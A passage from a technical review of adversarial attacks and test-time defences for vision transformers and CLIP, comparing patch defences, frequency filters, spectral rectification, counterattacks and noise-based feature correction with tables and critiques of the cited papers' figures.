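| LaVAN | 50 × 50 | 0.3% | 78.5% |
| GDPA | 40 × 40 | 31.9% | 77.2% |
| GDPA | 50 × 50 | 12.9% | 76.1% |

Accuracy recovers almost completely, far more than it does on CLIP with any defence against whole-image perturbations. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the defence, kept the patch's divergence below that of the most unusual clean token, and accounted for the three operations. They report that accuracy fell by no more than 15% compared with the clean baseline.

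Some of the published figures need checking. One top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among the model's five best guesses) is 100.3%, which is impossible. The results for the RP2 attack with two, three and four simultaneous patches are identical to those for the GDPA attack with a single patch at three sizes, which suggests a copying error.

The stated coverage is also puzzling. Chattopadhyay and colleagues set K so that the transformed tokens cover at least half of the patch, and illustrate this with K = 2. But two tokens of 16 by 16 pixels cover at most 32% of a 40-by-40 patch. Such a patch overlaps at least nine tokens, so at least seven tokens with altered pixels would not be transformed. Either the main tests used a larger K, or these patches stop working when they lose a small part, which would fit the one-pixel result.

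STRAP-ViT's success shows that the attack works through a few tokens and that the rest of the image contains enough information for the model to answer correctly. It is weaker evidence about attention than the temperature test, because transforming a token changes both its key and its value. The model may recover because the patch no longer attracts attention, or because the information the patch contributes is no longer harmful.

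### Whether spread-out attention is harder to attack

If concentrated attention makes a model vulnerable, spreading attention over more tokens should help. Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) make this general argument in *PatchGuard*. Their method detects and locates defects in industrial products and abnormalities in medical scans. Despite the name, the attacks on it are not adversarial patches but perturbations of the whole image by up to 8/255.

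Nafez and colleagues define a layer's attention degree as the average number of input tokens to which each output token attends. They sorted brain scans into five groups by attention degree and measured how much a PGD attack reduced the model's ability to locate tumours. The reduction tended to be smaller in groups with higher attention degrees, both for an ordinarily trained model and for one trained on attacked images. The second model also had higher attention degrees overall. This is a correlation across five groups. Scans that produce spread-out attention may differ in other ways, such as tumour size, that affect how easy they are to attack.

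Their theoretical argument asks how large a change the attacker must make to a layer's input to produce a desired change in its output. Let S be the matrix of attention weights and S⁺ its pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse that every matrix has. They derive

‖δ‖ ≤ λ ‖U‖

where δ is the required input change, λ is the largest eigenvalue of S⁺, and U combines the desired output change with the effect of the altered weights. If each token attends only to itself, S is the identity matrix and λ = 1. In other cases, they argue, λ is usually larger, so the attacker needs a larger perturbation.

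The conclusion does not follow from the inequality, which only gives an upper bound on how much the attacker needs. Raising that bound does not show that the attacker needs more. A proof of robustness would require a lower bound. The argument also fails in the extreme case of perfectly even attention. If every token attends equally to all n tokens, every entry of S is 1/n, S is its own pseudo-inverse, and λ is again 1. By this measure, perfectly even attention is no safer than attention in which each token attends only to itself, although PatchGuard's training encourages even attention.

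Spreading attention across tokens dilutes damage to one token but gives no protection against a change that all tokens share. When attention is even over n tokens, the output is the average of their values. If the attacker changes one value by a vector r and the weights stay even, the output changes by r/n, which for 196 tokens is about half a per cent of r. If the attacker changes every value by r, the output changes by the full r.

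PatchGuard's experiments provide better support than its theory. Nafez and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pushes attention in the last layer towards an even spread. They measured AUROC, the probability that the model scores a defective image higher than a normal one, which is 50% for guessing. On four datasets, the added term raised AUROC under attack by 8 to 11 points, from 60.7% to 71.1% on one of them, and lowered AUROC on clean images by one to three points. Replacing full attention with a sparse version, in which each token can attend to only some of the others, reduced AUROC under attack by 9 to 15 points.

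All these models had been trained on attacked images. Without that training, and with the rest of the method unchanged, AUROC under attack was only 11% to 16%, much worse than guessing. Spreading attention may help a model that has already learned more robust features, but it did very little to protect an ordinary model from a whole-image perturbation.

### From one region to the whole image

A test by Gu and colleagues connects the two kinds of attack. They limited the change to each pixel to about 8/255 and enlarged the attacked region. With a single square, the fooling rate was 4.1% for DeiT-small and 2.9% for ResNet50. With a region 32 pixels wide it was 38.7% and 20.9%, and with the whole image it was 100% for both. A small perturbation needs many squares to succeed, and once it covers them all, the vulnerability that had set the transformer apart no longer shows. (Both models are at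 the maximum, so a remaining difference could be hidden.)

A patch leaves the other tokens' values intact as they enter the first layer, so attention weight taken away from the patch goes to tokens that still describe the picture correctly. A whole-image perturbation changes every value from the start, so raising the temperature moves weight from some corrupted tokens to others, and a defence like STRAP-ViT has no small group of suspicious tokens to transform. Even a crop that would remove a patch entirely leaves part of a whole-image perturbation in place. Returning attention to the object in such an image gives the class token more of the object's values, which the attacker has also altered.

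## The view that defences remove the perturbation's fine detail

When a perturbation covers the whole image and corrupts every value that attention can draw on, a defence may have to act on the perturbation itself. On one simple account, the defence erases it. An attacker sets the perturbation pixel by pixel, so much of it should lie in detail finer than the shapes that identify an object. A filter that blurs fine detail would then disrupt the attack while leaving the object recognisable.

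### Spatial frequency and low-pass filters

Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own direction, strength and position. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of times it repeats across the image. A clear sky needs only low frequencies because its brightness changes slowly, while fur and sharp edges also need high ones. In an image 224 pixels wide, the highest frequency is 112 cycles, at which neighbouring pixels alternate between light and dark.

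The Fourier transform computes the strength and position of every pattern. For an image x of M by N pixels it is

F(u, v) = Σₘ Σₙ x(m, n) e^(−2πi(um/M + vn/N))

where u and v count the cycles in the two directions. A low-pass filter keeps the patterns below a cut-off frequency, sets the others to zero and converts the result back into an image. A Gaussian low-pass filter fades the higher frequencies out gradually instead of cutting them off.

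A linear filter G acts on the image x and the perturbation δ separately, since G(x + δ) = G(x) + G(δ). It works as a defence if G(x) still shows the object and G(δ) is too weak to change the model's prediction. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, while a noise-like perturbation has energy at all frequencies. A sharp low-pass filter with a cut-off of 40 cycles per image keeps only a tenth of the frequency components in a 224-pixel image. If the perturbation's energy is spread evenly, the filter leaves a tenth of that energy and about a third of the perturbation's size, reducing 4/255 to roughly 1.3/255. CLIP already fails at 1/255, so this reduction may not be enough, although the filtered perturbation is no longer the one the attacker optimised.

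### Five filters on supervised models

In 2021, Aldahdooh and colleagues tested five kinds of preprocessing on models trained with labelled images. They took 1,000 ImageNet images that all ten of their models classified correctly, attacked them with PGD at ε = 4/255 and applied each operation to the result. The attacks in this comparison were defence-unaware. (Most of the recovery disappears when the attacker takes the filters into account.)

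The JPEG compression uses a quality setting of 65%. The table gives the top-1 error (the share of images for which the model's first choice is wrong) after each operation. T2T-ViT-24 is a hybrid that repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens before the main transformer layers.

| Preprocessing | ViT-B/16 | T2T-ViT-24 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Median filter | 97.2% | 52.3% | 61.4% |
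| Crop and rescale | 96.4% | 67.4% | 86.8% |
| JPEG | 90.2% | 23.9% | 27.9% |
| Total variation minimisation | 58.5% | 21.2% | 26.3% |
| Non-local means | 35.9% | 18.1% | 26.9% |

JPEG compression restores about three-quarters of the correct predictions in the hybrid and the convolutional network, but fewer than a tenth in ViT-B/16. Results for the smaller ViT-S/16 and the larger ViT-L/16 are similar, with error rates of 91.8% and 88.2% after JPEG. Aldahdooh and colleagues conclude that defences that mainly reduce high frequencies do not work on plain vision transformers.

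Architecture may not be the whole reason. VGG16, an older convolutional network, still misclassifies 73.8% of images after JPEG compression and 94.1% after median filtering. Unlike the hybrids and convolutional networks, the plain transformers were also pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet, so the models differ in training as well as architecture.

The cropping result also counts against the idea that small changes easily disrupt the attack on ViT-B/16. An adversarial patch computed for one position nearly always fails after a one-pixel shift. Cropping and rescaling shifts parts of the image by up to two pixels, yet the whole-image perturbation still fools ViT-B/16 on 96.4% of images. However, cropping barely moves the centre of the image, so it is a much milder change than shrinking a padded image to 78% of its width.

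### Which frequencies do the harm

Findings conflict on which frequencies contain most of a perturbation's energy. Aldahdooh and colleagues found that the energy of attacks on ResNet50 was centred on low frequencies, while that of attacks on plain transformers was spread across the spectrum. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) also reports that attacks on ViT-B/16 need almost the whole spectrum. But *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) reports nearly the reverse for an attack on the phases of an image's wave patterns, with distortion concentrated in high frequencies for ResNet50 and mainly in low ones for the other models. Different attacks may well distribute their energy differently, and a band with a lot of energy does not necessarily cause the error.

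A more informative method is to remove part of the perturbation and leave the picture alone. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) does this on ImageNet. It takes a finished PGD perturbation, keeps only its low or only its high frequencies, and adds what remains to the clean image. The low part contains patterns of up to about 16 cycles across the picture, or roughly one per patch of ViT-B/16. With a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255, accuracy was as follows:

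| Model | No attack | Low part only | High part only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2% | 77.7% | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

The high-frequency part of the perturbation is almost enough on its own to defeat the hybrid and the convolutional network. ViT-B/16 still classifies a third of the images correctly under it, so something else in the perturbation must also matter. The two filters together omit about a quarter of the patterns, those that are fine in one direction and coarse in the other, such as thin vertical stripes. These omitted patterns may account for some of the remaining harm.

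Even in ViT-B/16, the perturbation's high frequencies do more harm than its low frequencies. Removing everything above the lowest frequencies brings accuracy back to 55.8%, about three-quarters of its clean level. Removing fine detail therefore does help a plain transformer if the removal extends to low enough frequencies. JPEG and median filtering may fail only because they leave too much of the perturbation's middle range.

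Experiments on small images also support this view. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, passed attacked images through low-pass filters with gradually higher cut-offs. Accuracy rose as the picture became clearer, then fell to zero as more of the perturbation came through. At the lowest cut-offs, convolutional networks had almost the same accuracy on filtered clean and attacked images, while ViT-B/16, DeiT-B and Swin-B already showed a gap of 10 to 20 points. The transformers' accuracy also began to fall at lower frequencies than that of the convolutional networks.

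Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks on transformers act through low and middle frequencies. They tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, so what counts as high-frequency detail in them would be coarse in an ImageNet image. But the gap at low cut-offs means a low-pass filter cannot fully restore these models' accuracy, however much it removes.

### Why non-local means works where JPEG fails

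JPEG divides a picture into 8×8-pixel blocks, measures the strength of 64 wave patterns in each block, and rounds each strength to a multiple of a fixed step. At quality 65, the steps in the standard brightness table range from 7 for some coarse patterns to 85 for some fine ones. A perturbation of 4/255 changes a typical strength by at most about 4. If a fine pattern is nearly absent from the picture, rounding removes that change.

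JPEG rounds the strength of patterns of up to 28 cycles across the picture in steps of only 7 to 11. These patterns usually have substantial strength in the picture already, so adding 4 moves their strength to the next step often enough that, on average, the change survives intact. JPEG therefore keeps much of the range between 16 and 28 cycles, which the low-frequency test on ViT-B/16 removed. This is consistent with accuracies of 9.8% after JPEG and 55.8% in that test, although the attacks differed in strength.

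Non-local means removes detail differently, by averaging each small region with similar ones found in a window of 23 by 23 pixels. Averaging preserves the content these regions share and largely cancels the perturbation, whether fine or coarse, because it varies from one region to the next. If 25 similar regions had independent perturbations, averaging them would reduce the perturbation to a fifth of its original size. The attack can do little to change which regions count as similar, because the filter's strength setting of 0.07, about 18/255 of the brightness range, is well above the attack's size.

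In smooth areas, non-local means removes more fine detail than JPEG and more of the middle frequencies. It keeps edges sharp because it averages only regions that look alike. Aldahdooh and colleagues similarly explain the success of non-local means and total variation minimisation by saying that both try to restore the original image while preserving its structure and contours. They did not report how close the filtered images came to the clean ones, which would show whether the 64.1% of images that ViT-B/16 classifies correctly after non-local means are the ones from which the filter removed most of the perturbation.

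### CLIP's features under a low-pass filter

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) appears to contradict the 2021 result. Nie, Zhang and colleagues passed 1,000 ImageNet images through low-pass filters of increasing strength and measured the cosine similarity between CLIP's features before and after filtering. The features of clean images stayed similar even under heavy filtering, but those of attacked images changed abruptly once the filter removed middle and high frequencies, even for perturbations as small as 1/255.

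Images with Gaussian noise of up to 4/255 behaved like clean ones, so not every faint, fine-grained pattern causes the collapse. But the test measures only whether the feature moves, and a feature can leave its attacked position without ending up near the correct class name. Attacked features also move further than clean ones when test-time padding adds a border, so they may be unstable under changes other than the loss of high frequencies.

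To explain why attacks would favour fine detail, Nie and colleagues computed the gradient of CLIP's loss with respect to the strength of each frequency. For ViT-B/16, 89.0% of the gradient's energy lies in the middle and high frequencies, and for the other versions of CLIP the share is 89% to 95%.

These percentages may largely reflect how many frequencies lie outside the low band. Nie and colleagues do not say where that band ends. If it ends at 40 cycles, the radius of the filter in their defence, it contains 10.0% of the frequencies in a 224-pixel image, so a gradient with its energy spread evenly over all frequencies would also have 90% of it outside the band. For the version of CLIP that takes 336-pixel images, an even gradient would have 95.5% outside, and they measured 94.8%. On this assumption, CLIP's gradient is not markedly concentrated at high frequencies but spread across the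 spectrum, much like the perturbations that earlier work found for supervised vision transformers.

They also restricted attacks to particular frequency bands. Low-frequency attacks moved the features only a little, and needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks did at 2/255. This is better evidence that fine detail gives an attacker an advantage. Part of that advantage may again come from the number of patterns available, since a low-frequency band contains few to combine.

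Their mathematical argument is weaker. Let G be the filter, P = I − G the part of an image that it removes, and J the matrix that describes how the encoder's output responds to small changes in the input. They approximate the feature change caused by filtering as

½‖f(x) − f(Gx)‖² ≈ ½‖JPx‖²

The direction in pixel space that reduces this quantity fastest is −PJᵀJPx. They compare it with the perturbation δ and obtain

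⟨−PJᵀJPδ, δ⟩ = −‖JPδ‖² < 0

so that an attacker who tries to keep the features stable under filtering would be working against the attack. But this step puts δ in the place of x. The attacked image is the clean image plus δ, which gives an additional term, −δᵀPJᵀJPx_clean, that could be positive or negative. The inequality also holds for any perturbation with some fine detail to which the encoder responds, so it cannot explain why an attack would contain mostly fine detail in the first place.

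### What a plain low-pass filter recovers

Accuracy after filtering tests the view that defences remove the perturbation's fine detail more directly than feature similarity does. Nie and colleagues include a plain low-pass filter as a baseline on sixteen datasets. Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, the filter raises the average robust accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 from 1.0% to 34.5%, while clean accuracy falls from 63.6% to 56.7%. Robust accuracy reaches 24.7% with ViT-B/32 and about 48% with ViT-L/14.

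Wang and colleagues list the same figures for this filter as *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* does on all sixteen datasets with ViT-B/16. Four of the six also worked on that paper, so the two tables are best treated as one measurement. Neither paper gives the filter's cut-off frequency, and both say only that they kept each baseline's original settings.

When Nie and colleagues raised the attack budget to 4/255 and the number of steps to 50, the filter's average recovery on ViT-B/16 fell to 22.5%. A drop is expected if the filter removes a roughly constant share of the perturbation, because more of the perturbation then remains after a larger attack.

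On satellite images, the filter lowers clean accuracy only from 42.9% to 41.6%, but robust accuracy with the filter is just 4.9% under the weaker attack. Loss of useful detail cannot explain this drop, so the coarse part of the perturbation, which passes through the filter, must be causing it. On Caltech101, the filter restores accuracy to 65.6%, compared with 81.3% for filtered clean images.

The disagreement with the 2021 study is therefore smaller than it first appears. Aldahdooh and colleagues used only images that the models had classified correctly, so their figures should be compared with CLIP's recovery as a share of its clean accuracy. With the low-pass filter, that share is 54% at 1/255 and 35% at 4/255. For the supervised ViT-B/16 at 4/255, JPEG recovers 10%, total variation minimisation 42% and non-local means 64%. Both CLIP figures fall within this range, and CLIP's features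 can change sharply under filtering even when its accuracy recovers only partly.

The remaining difference could come from the filter, the attack or the training. JPEG and the median filter leave much of the middle frequency range intact, while a low-pass filter with a low enough cut-off removes it. The main experiment on CLIP used a quarter of the 2021 budget. At equal budgets, the 2021 attack was probably weaker, because each of its ten steps was a tenth of the budget, so a pixel could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. CLIP learned from captions, while the supervised models learned from class labels. Running the same filter and attack on a supervised ViT-B/16 and on CLIP's ViT-B/16 would isolate the effect of training, but neither group did this.

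### A recovery that leaves the perturbation in place

The defence that Nie and colleagues built on their filter test recovers far more accuracy than filtering alone. Contrastive spectral rectification (CSR) first makes a filtered copy x_low of the input, using a Gaussian filter with a radius of 40. If the features of the input and the copy have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, CSR classifies the input unchanged. Otherwise it searches for an added change r that maximises

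cos(f(x + r), f(x_low)) − λ cos(f(x + r), f(x))

The first term pulls the feature towards that of the filtered copy, and the second pushes it away from that of the attacked image. CSR takes three steps of 2/255 each, limits the total change to 4/255 and keeps the version with the highest score. CLIP then classifies x + r, and the filtered copy serves only as a guide.

With ViT-B/16 under PGD at 1/255, CSR raises average robust accuracy to 58.1%, compared with 34.5% for the plain filter and 51.2% for R-TPT. Its clean accuracy is 62.9%. Nie and colleagues report no attack computed against CSR itself.

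Erasing the perturbation cannot explain this recovery. Each step of the defence moves a pixel value by 2/255, so the total change to any value is 0, 2/255 or 4/255 in either direction. The attacker moved each value by at most 1/255, so any value the defence changes ends at least 1/255 from its clean value. No pixel value therefore ends up closer to the clean image than it was after the attack, and most end up further away. The total difference across all frequencies cannot have shrunk either, because the Fourier transform preserves energy, though some of it may have moved from one band to another.

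Larger perturbations should also be harder to erase, and the plain filter does recover less at 4/255, but CSR recovers more. Under 50 steps of PGD at 4/255, its average robust accuracy rises to 64.4%, slightly above undefended CLIP's 63.6% on clean images. At 1/255, CSR also exceeds clean accuracy on individual datasets. It correctly classifies 31.2% of attacked aircraft pictures, compared with CLIP's 23.1% on the clean ones. Restoring the original image exactly would only return accuracy to its clean level.

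Nie and colleagues suggest that attacked images contain information about the direction of the decision boundary, and that CSR uses it. The attacker knows the true class and pushes the feature away from it, so pushing back along the same path can lead towards the true class even when CLIP had misclassified the clean image. Their results for other kinds of attack fit this explanation. CSR's clean accuracy on ImageNet is 62.5%. Its robust accuracy is 60.3% when the attacker pushes the feature away from the true class name, 49.7% when the attacker ignores class names and moves the feature away from its original position, and 46.9% when the attacker steers it towards a chosen wrong class. The last two attacks may also be harder to undo for other reasons.

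Removing one term at a time shows how much the filtered copy contributes. Average robust accuracy is 58.1% with both terms. It falls to 36.2% with only the pull towards the copy, close to the plain filter's 34.5%, and to 35.5% with only the push away from the attacked feature, which does not use the copy after detection. The push-only figure may be too low, because the search starts at the attacked image, where the similarity is at its maximum and its gradient is zero.

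CSR depends on the attack adding fine detail that a filter can remove from the copy used as a guide, even though the image CLIP finally classifies still contains that detail. Nie and colleagues tested CSR against an attack that changes the colours of the whole picture through smooth curves and adds no fine pattern that a filter could remove. CSR raised accuracy only from 2.2% to 3.7%. They attribute the failure to the filtered copy, which keeps the altered colours and so pulls the feature in the wrong direction. The detector may also have missed many of these images, since filtering would change their features little.

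## The view that strong disturbance dislodges fragile features

CSR restores accuracy while leaving the perturbation in the image, so an attacked feature may be easy to move even when the pixels stay corrupted. On this view, an attack drives the image's feature vector into a small region of feature space, where it stays under slight disturbance. A large disturbance pushes it out, and it then moves back towards the right class. If so, any strong enough change to the image should work as a defence. A full account must explain both why the feature leaves its attacked position and why it ends up near the right class name instead of another wrong one.

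### False stability and the counterattack

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, added uniform random noise n to images and measured how far CLIP's image feature f moved, relative to its length:

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

A relative drift τ of 0.2 means that the noise moved the feature by a fifth of its length. On samples of 100 images from each of 16 datasets, noise of 1/255 or 4/255 moved the features of attacked images less than those of clean ones. Xing and colleagues call this false stability. They also noticed that the drift of attacked images rises disproportionately once the noise is large enough, but their defence does not use this.

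Their mathematical explanation of false stability is unconvincing. They argue that the attack follows the direction in which the encoder responds most strongly, and that random noise has only a tiny component in that direction. But the component is just as tiny at a clean image. For small noise n, the drift is about ‖Jn‖, where J is the matrix of the encoder's responses to small pixel changes. If the noise values are independent with variance s², the expected squared drift is s² times the sum of the squares of all entries of J, so a strong response in one direction can only increase it. False stability requires this sum to be smaller at the attacked image than at the clean one, relative to the length of the feature. The argument does not show this, so the cause of false stability remains unproven.

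To push an image's feature away from its current position, the test-time counterattack (TTC) looks for

δ* = arg max ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ 4/255 for every pixel value i

TTC starts from random noise within this budget, because the distance has no useful gradient at δ = 0, and computes τ for that noise. If τ is 0.2 or more, the image is not falsely stable, so TTC stops and keeps the noise. Otherwise it takes two gradient steps and computes a weighted sum of the starting noise and the two later perturbations, with 87% of the weight on the last.

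Xing and colleagues tested TTC on CLIP ViT-B/32 against ten-step PGD and averaged the results over 16 datasets. For the stronger attack, they raised the number of counterattack steps to five.

| Defence | Attacked at 1/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Random noise of 4/255 | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| Hedge defence | 13.8% | 1.2% |
| Average over nine flips and crops | 33.3% | 7.8% |
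| TTC | 39.2% | 20.6% |

Average clean accuracy falls from 61.5% to 59.8% with two steps and to 56.0% with five. The loss is much larger on ImageNet, where five steps reduce clean accuracy from 59.7% to 34.0%.

Random noise with the same maximum size as the counterattack recovers almost no accuracy, so at this size the effect depends on the direction of the change. The counterattack's objective contains no class names and only maximizes the feature's distance from its starting point, yet the feature often ends up near the correct class.

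Raising TTC's drift threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 makes it counterattack nearly every image. Robust accuracy at 1/255 then rises from 57.9% to 59.3% on pets, but from 28.8% to 52.4% on CIFAR-10. Many attacked CIFAR-10 images must therefore drift by more than 0.2 under weak noise. Attacked images may still drift less than clean ones on average, but a fixed threshold does not identify them reliably.

### The opposite claim from hedge defence

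In 2021, Wu and colleagues reported the opposite, that small noise disturbs attacked images more than clean ones. Their hedge defence, as Xing and colleagues describe it, perturbs the image to raise the cross-entropy loss for all classes at once. Wu and colleagues found that the loss surface is smoother around the true class, so a perturbation that raises every loss should raise the true class's loss least.

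They applied it to models trained on attacked images, whereas Xing and colleagues studied ordinary CLIP. The two groups may also have meant different things by stability. If an attack only just crosses a class boundary, small noise can easily reverse the prediction, even if the feature moves very little. An attack on ordinary CLIP can push the feature far past the boundary, where the same noise does not change the prediction. This would explain both findings, but it is an untested inference from the two set-ups.

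### The crossover between weak and strong noise

In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) measured the drift over a much wider range of noise. Their main model is a ViT-L/14 version of CLIP trained on DataComp-1B, a large collection of image–text pairs. Across eight datasets, it correctly classifies 76.1% of clean images and 0.01% of images attacked with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255.

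Attacked features drift slightly less than clean ones under weak noise, as Xing and colleagues had found, but much further under strong noise. Malik and colleagues found this reversal with uniform and Gaussian noise, at attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255, on ImageNet and four variants of it, and in the original CLIP ViT-L/14. It also appears when the attacker ignores class names and pushes the feature away from its clean position. Strong changes of colour and geometry also move attacked features further than clean ones, as does the border in test-time padding.

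Accuracy changes in the same range. Uniform noise of 4/255 gives no effective protection, but uniform noise of up to 48/255, twelve times the attack budget, raises robust accuracy to 60.5%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.12 raises it to 60.4%. Uniform noise of 48/255 has a standard deviation of about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the two kinds of noise have similar strength and restore accuracy to almost the same level. This supports their conclusion that the strength of the disturbance matters more than its type.

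The crossover only partly reconciles Wu's claim with Xing's. Attacked images can be more or less stable than unattacked ones, depending on the noise. But Wu and colleagues' claim was about small noise and models trained on attacked images, and Malik and colleagues find almost no difference between the two curves in such models.

### Where the features go

Malik and colleagues also measured where the attacked features end up, because the distance a feature drifts does not show its destination. As the noise rose from 4/255 to 48/255, the attacked features steadily approached those of clean images with noise added, both in cosine similarity and in distance. They did not return to the features of the undisturbed clean images, because the noise itself moves features.

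The accuracies are consistent with this view. Noise of 48/255 lowers clean accuracy from 76.1% to about 65.5% (inferred from the reported average), only five points above the 60.5% for attacked images with the same noise. Strong noise therefore removes most of the difference in accuracy between clean and attacked images, but makes both harder to recognise.

The drift, the distances and the accuracies are measurements. The geometry that Malik and colleagues use to explain them is conjecture. They suppose that clean features lie on a broad "semantic manifold", a surface on which related images are neighbours, and that an attack traps the feature in a local basin off this surface. No one has measured the width of such a basin or shown that it has an edge. A basin with an edge would suggest a sudden escape for each image, whereas the published averages move gradually. (Averages over many images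 would look gradual even if each escape were sudden.)

A simpler account needs no basin. If noise n is added to an attacked image x + δ, the feature is approximately

f(x + δ + n) ≈ f(x + n) + J(x + n)δ

where J(x + n) describes how the encoder responds to small changes around the noisy image. The attacker fitted δ to the encoder's responses near the original image. If strong noise changes those responses enough, δ acts like any other faint pattern of the same size, and such patterns do little harm: random noise of 4/255 left clean accuracy at 61.6% in the tests by Xing and colleagues. The attacked feature would then land close to f(x + n), where the noisy clean image lands.

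This account also predicts the crossover. The attack has moved the feature far from the clean one, so a disturbance that brings it back must also move it far. The large drift and the return then measure the same movement, so the crossover adds little independent support for a basin. To test the simpler account directly, one could add identical noise to the clean and attacked versions of an image and measure the distance between their features as the noise increases.

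### Models trained on attacked images

Malik and colleagues predicted that the crossover would vanish in models trained to resist attacks, because such training brings clean and attacked features together. They tested FARE, a CLIP model fine-tuned on attacked ImageNet images, and DeltaCLIP-L, which was trained on attacked images at large scale. In both models, clean and attacked features drifted by almost the same amount at every noise level, and adding noise did not meaningfully improve robust accuracy.

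They take this as support for the fragile basin. The result is consistent with one, but an attack that moves the feature less also leaves less distance for noise to undo, whatever the shape of the surrounding space. Xing and colleagues found that fine-tuning on attacked images reduces the drift of clean features under random noise by orders of magnitude, so the fine-tuned encoders respond weakly to small pixel changes in general.

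Errors under attack are not always fragile, which limits how far the explanation reaches. FARE still misclassifies about three-quarters of attacked images and DeltaCLIP-L about half, and noise does not repair these errors. The counterattack also helps much less with two of the three fine-tuned models that Xing and colleagues tried. At 1/255, it adds 36.5 points to ordinary CLIP but only 2.5 to TeCoA and 2.1 to PMG-AFT, another model fine-tuned on attacked images. It adds 13.9 points to Xing and colleagues' version of FARE, which remains more sensitive to pixel changes than TeCoA or PMG-AFT.

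### Correcting the feature beyond the noisy average

Noise-anchored feature correction (AOM) uses the return of the features directly. Like ReACT-CLIP, it moves the feature f to f + α(m − f). Its anchor m is the average feature over noisy copies of the image. Malik and colleagues' drift gating adds noise of 24/255 to the image, measures the feature's drift, and applies a correction such as AOM only if the drift exceeds 0.85. For features of length one, that threshold corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees.

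With Gaussian noise of 0.12 in the anchor, the results on the DataComp model were:

| α | Clean, no gate | Attacked, no gate | Clean, gated | Attacked, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62.3% | 58.9% | 73.3% | 57.9% |
| 1.2 | 57.5% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 69.8% |
| 1.4 | 53.9% | 73.7% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

At α = 1.4, gating raises the average of clean and attacked accuracy from 63.8% to 72.7%, and uniform noise gives almost the same result. (The paper's abstract gives 68.4% and 73.2% for AOM, but these figures match the results for prompt tuning.) The gate leaves about 90% of clean images unchanged, but it works badly on satellite images. When Malik and colleagues added a gated counterattack to R-TPT, clean accuracy fell from 55.0% to 43.7% on satellite images and by at most about one percentage point on the other seven datasets. The features of clean satellite images evidently also drift a lot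 under noise, so high drift is not specific to attacks.

The ungated columns are more useful for explaining why accuracy recovers. With α = 1, attacked images score slightly below clean images given the same treatment, as one would expect if noise simply restores the features, but with α = 1.4 the attacked images score almost 20 points above the clean ones.

A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the attack displaces the clean feature f by a, the noise displaces it by b, and the anchor still contains a fraction ρ of the attack's displacement. The corrected feature is then

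f + αb + (1 − α(1 − ρ)) a

For a clean image, a is zero and the correction only multiplies the harm done by the noise, which matches the falling clean accuracy. For an attacked image, removing the attack could at best make the last term zero, which would give the same result as the clean image. A better result requires a negative last term, which means the correction pushes the feature in the direction opposite to the attack. If a fifth of the displacement survives in the anchor (ρ = 0.2), this happens when α exceeds 1.25.

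This fits the suggestion by Nie and colleagues that CSR gains by pushing back along the attacker's path. The counterattack shows the same asymmetry. Without a gate, TTC raises the DataComp model's accuracy on attacked images to 70.9% but lowers its accuracy on clean images to 21.3%. Moving a feature away from its current position is harmful in general and helps only when an attack put it there. On these figures, dislodging the feature recovers about 60% accuracy on this model, and the rest of the recovery comes from information in the attack.

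### Counterattacks on several views

*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) also replaces TTC's test for false stability with a test for high drift. Its multi-view guided adaptive counterattack (MAC) uses the original image and one copy with small random changes, such as rotation, blur or a colour shift. MAC counterattacks each view separately for four steps, with a budget of 8/255.

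To set the strength of each counterattack, MAC alters the view once more and measures the relative drift d of its feature. It then multiplies the counterattack by a weight between 0 and 1,

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − 0.7) / 0.01))

which is 0.5 at d = 0.7 and practically 0 or 1 a short distance to either side. Finally it averages the two views' similarities to each class name.

On ten datasets with ViT-B/32, under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, MAC has a robust accuracy of 45.2%, against 37.5% for R-TPT and 6.8% for TTC. Its clean accuracy is 58.7%, almost the same as without a defence. The second view contributes nearly five points, so most of the recovery comes from the counterattack. When Kim and Um put TTC's test for false stability back into MAC, robust accuracy became very low.

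In their measurements, drift under these alterations rises steadily with the attack budget. A threshold on drift should therefore miss weak attacks, and Malik and colleagues found this in their tests for ReACT-CLIP. MAC classified 33.3% of images correctly under a ten-step attack at 4/255 but only 23.7% at 1/255, although the weaker perturbation is easier to undo once a defence acts on it.

### Why published results for TTC range from 7% to 70%

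Li and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 6.8% for TTC, while *Beyond False Stability* reports 69.7% on attacked images and 61.7% on clean ones, an average of 65.7%. The two robust accuracies are too far apart to describe the same set-up.

All the published figures below are for attacks at 4/255:

| Source | CLIP model | Attack steps | Datasets | TTC's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 100 | 8 | 6.8% |
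| Kim and Um | ViT-B/32 | 100 | 10 | 6.8% |
| Xing and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 10 | 16 | 20.6% |
| Malik and colleagues (*ReACT-CLIP*) | ViT-B/32 | 10 | 12 | 23.3% |
| Malik and colleagues (*ReACT-CLIP*) | ViT-B/32 | 100 | 9 | 31.3% |
| Malik and colleagues (*Beyond False Stability*) | ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 100 | 8 | 69.7% |

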